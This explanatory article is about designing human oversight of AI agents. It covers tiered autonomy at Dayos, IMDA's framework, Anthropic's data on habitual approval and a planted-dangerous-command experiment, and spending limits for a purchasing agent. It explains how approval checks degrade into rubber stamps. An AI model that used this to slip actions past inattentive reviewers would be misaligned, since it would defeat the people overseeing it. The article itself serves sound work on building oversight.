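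Dayos, a business software company, decided how much its own IT support agent could do alone by scoring each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

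The scheme is sensible, but it shows how easily people can overrate reversibility. An action is reversible only if someone notices the error before the harm is done. Dayos classes access requests as fully reversible and puts them in the first group. If the agent gives an employee access to the wrong folder, the company can withdraw the access two weeks later, but the employee may already have read the files.

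### Who answers for an approval

IMDA divides responsibility among four groups. Leaders set the goals, the permitted uses and the limits on data. Product teams build, test and monitor the agent, security teams protect it from attack, and users follow the rules and report faults. At the accounting firm PwC Singapore, where agents draft sections of internal reports, specialists check each draft, but a separate "use case owner" has to make sure there is appropriate human oversight. The owner is therefore responsible for a specialist's workload, for example if the specialist gets 80 drafts a day.

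To keep people from approving by habit, the framework also recommends that requests be short and make the risk clear, and high-risk ones can require a written reason. If nobody is available to approve an action, the software should refuse it by default. Version 1.5 added two warning signs of habitual approval, which are rarely rejecting or changing anything and responding very quickly.

Neither sign proves neglect, for the same reason that a bank's low override rate doesn't. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from the norm, but this could single out the only careful reviewer on a team where everyone else approves everything.

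### How often people approve, and how often they interrupt

The best usage data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers use of the company's own agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the setting. New users automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work), compared with 5% for new users.

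Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. These figures are rough because an AI model classified the actions, often without information about the customer's whole system. They suggest that if an organization required approval only before irreversible actions, its reviewers would get about 8 requests per 1,000 actions.

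By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's requests to take a single action but rejecting 39% of the plans it proposed before starting work, according to Anthropic. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them, though most of the commands were probably safe.

In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated AI check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

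The published counts also show that the testers would have added little to the automated check. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that it let through, about 5%. If their refusals had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16. As with the radiologists, the people and the AI mostly detected the same things.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an employee would. Anthropic also sells the product, and it doesn't report how often the check wrongly blocked safe commands in the experiment. But even if employees did three times as well as the testers, they would miss most of the dangerous commands. Anthropic has since made the automated check the default on most plans, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice will help only if people review changes less often, and with better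 information, than the testers did.

### Trust or neglect?

A person may stop approving each step because they have learned which steps the agent gets right and now watch for the others. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But someone who has grown tired of the requests would also approve more of them and intervene less.

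The rise in interruptions is weak evidence of trust, because interrupting is the main way to stop an agent that no longer asks for approval. Anthropic interprets the rise as a sign of active monitoring, but people also interrupt for reasons other than safety. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help.

Knowing whether people interrupt an agent at the right moments would be more informative than knowing how many requests they approve by hand. Suppose a user interrupts 90 of 1,000 turns, and a later audit finds that 30 of the 1,000 contained a serious error. Random interruptions would stop about 3 of those 30. A user who stopped 20 was paying attention, even if they approved few requests by hand.

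An organization could look for several such differences:

| Evidence | Justified trust | Neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, or errors an audit finds later | The person stops most of the serious ones | The person stops few of them |
| Where the person uses automatic approval | For routine work that is easy to undo | Everywhere, including payments and customer data |
| What happens when an update makes the agent worse | The person soon intervenes more | Nothing changes |
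| The record of an important approval | It gives a reason that someone else can test | It says "approved" |

The last row draws on *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026), which distinguishes approving an agent's work from understanding it. Lumbroso proposes that every important choice be recorded with the condition that would have reversed it. Without that condition, nobody can distinguish the decision from a rubber stamp. For example, an agent might write that it chose supplier B because supplier A can't deliver by Friday. A second person can test this by changing A's delivery date in a copy of the file and seeing whether the agent now chooses A. Lumbroso's own examples are mostly from one person's projects, so it isn't yet known whether such records help reviewers catch more errors. Writing them also takes time, which would be wasted on routine steps.

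### A purchasing agent with a spending limit

When an agent places orders, the limit above which a person must approve them should be based on how much money the organization couldn't get back, rather than on the price. Suppose a food company uses an agent to order packaging. (The company and its figures are invented.) It can return $5,000 worth of plain boxes for a 10% fee, so ordering them by mistake costs $500. A mistaken order for $2,000 worth of printed labels costs the full $2,000, because nobody else can use them.

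The company can calculate where to set it. A review takes a buyer 10 minutes and costs $10. If 2% of orders are wrong and the buyer catches 40% of those, a review is worth its cost when

0.02 × 0.4 × loss > $10

or when the possible loss is above $1,250. This ignores correct orders that the buyer wrongly rejects, which would raise the limit a little.

Only 1.2% of orders are still wrong after the first review, so a second reviewer has less to find. If the second reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the first and catches only 10% of those that remain, the second review pays for itself on orders above about $8,300. The company rounds this threshold up to $10,000.

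| Step | Can the company undo it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Read stock levels, compare prices, draft orders | Nothing has left the company yet | The agent |
| Place an order with a possible loss of up to $1,250 | Usually, by cancelling or returning the goods | The agent, within hourly and monthly limits |
| Place an order with a possible loss of $1,250 to $10,000 | In part | One buyer |
| Place an order with a possible loss above $10,000 | Hardly | Two people, who decide separately |
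| Add a supplier or change a supplier's bank details | Not once money has gone to the wrong account | Two people, one of whom phones the supplier |
| Pay the week's invoices | Rarely | One buyer, who sees invoices that don't match an order or delivery first |
| Raise the agent's own limits | Not relevant | The finance director; the agent has no access to this setting |

The agent also needs a limit on how many orders it can place per hour. Suppose a faulty stock figure makes it place one small order after another, and a supervisor needs half an hour to notice and stop it. At 200 orders an hour, the company could lose 100 × $1,250 = $125,000, even though each order was small enough to go through without approval. A limit of 10 orders an hour cuts this to $6,250 and hardly slows normal work, since 900 small orders a month come to about five per working hour. The company could also hold each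 order for an hour before sending it, so that a person can still cancel it.

Waiting for approval can also do harm. If both reviewers are away, a large order should wait, but production might stop if an ingredient runs out. The finance director can approve an emergency order in advance, limited to a named item, a maximum quantity and an existing supplier.

If 90 orders a month need one reviewer and 10 need two, the buyers make 110 reviews, or about five per working day. These take 18 hours a month, whereas reviewing every order once would take 167. With so few requests, the buyers have time to look at the stock figure behind an order as well as the order itself. They could also approve a weekly purchasing plan, since Claude Code users questioned plans much more often than single steps.

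Afterwards, an auditor checks a random 50 of the 900 orders that ran without approval, and every order that hit a limit. The auditor also plants a few wrong orders among the requests for approval and makes sure none goes out. If all 50 randomly chosen orders in a month are correct, the company has good evidence only that the error rate is below about 6%. After three months without an error, it could be fairly confident that the rate is below 2%, as it assumed when it set the limit. After a year, or 600 checked orders, without an error, it could assume a rate of 0.5% and raise the limit for orders that run without approval to $5,000. A new version of the agent would need new evidence, so the limit should go back to $1,250 until the company has it.
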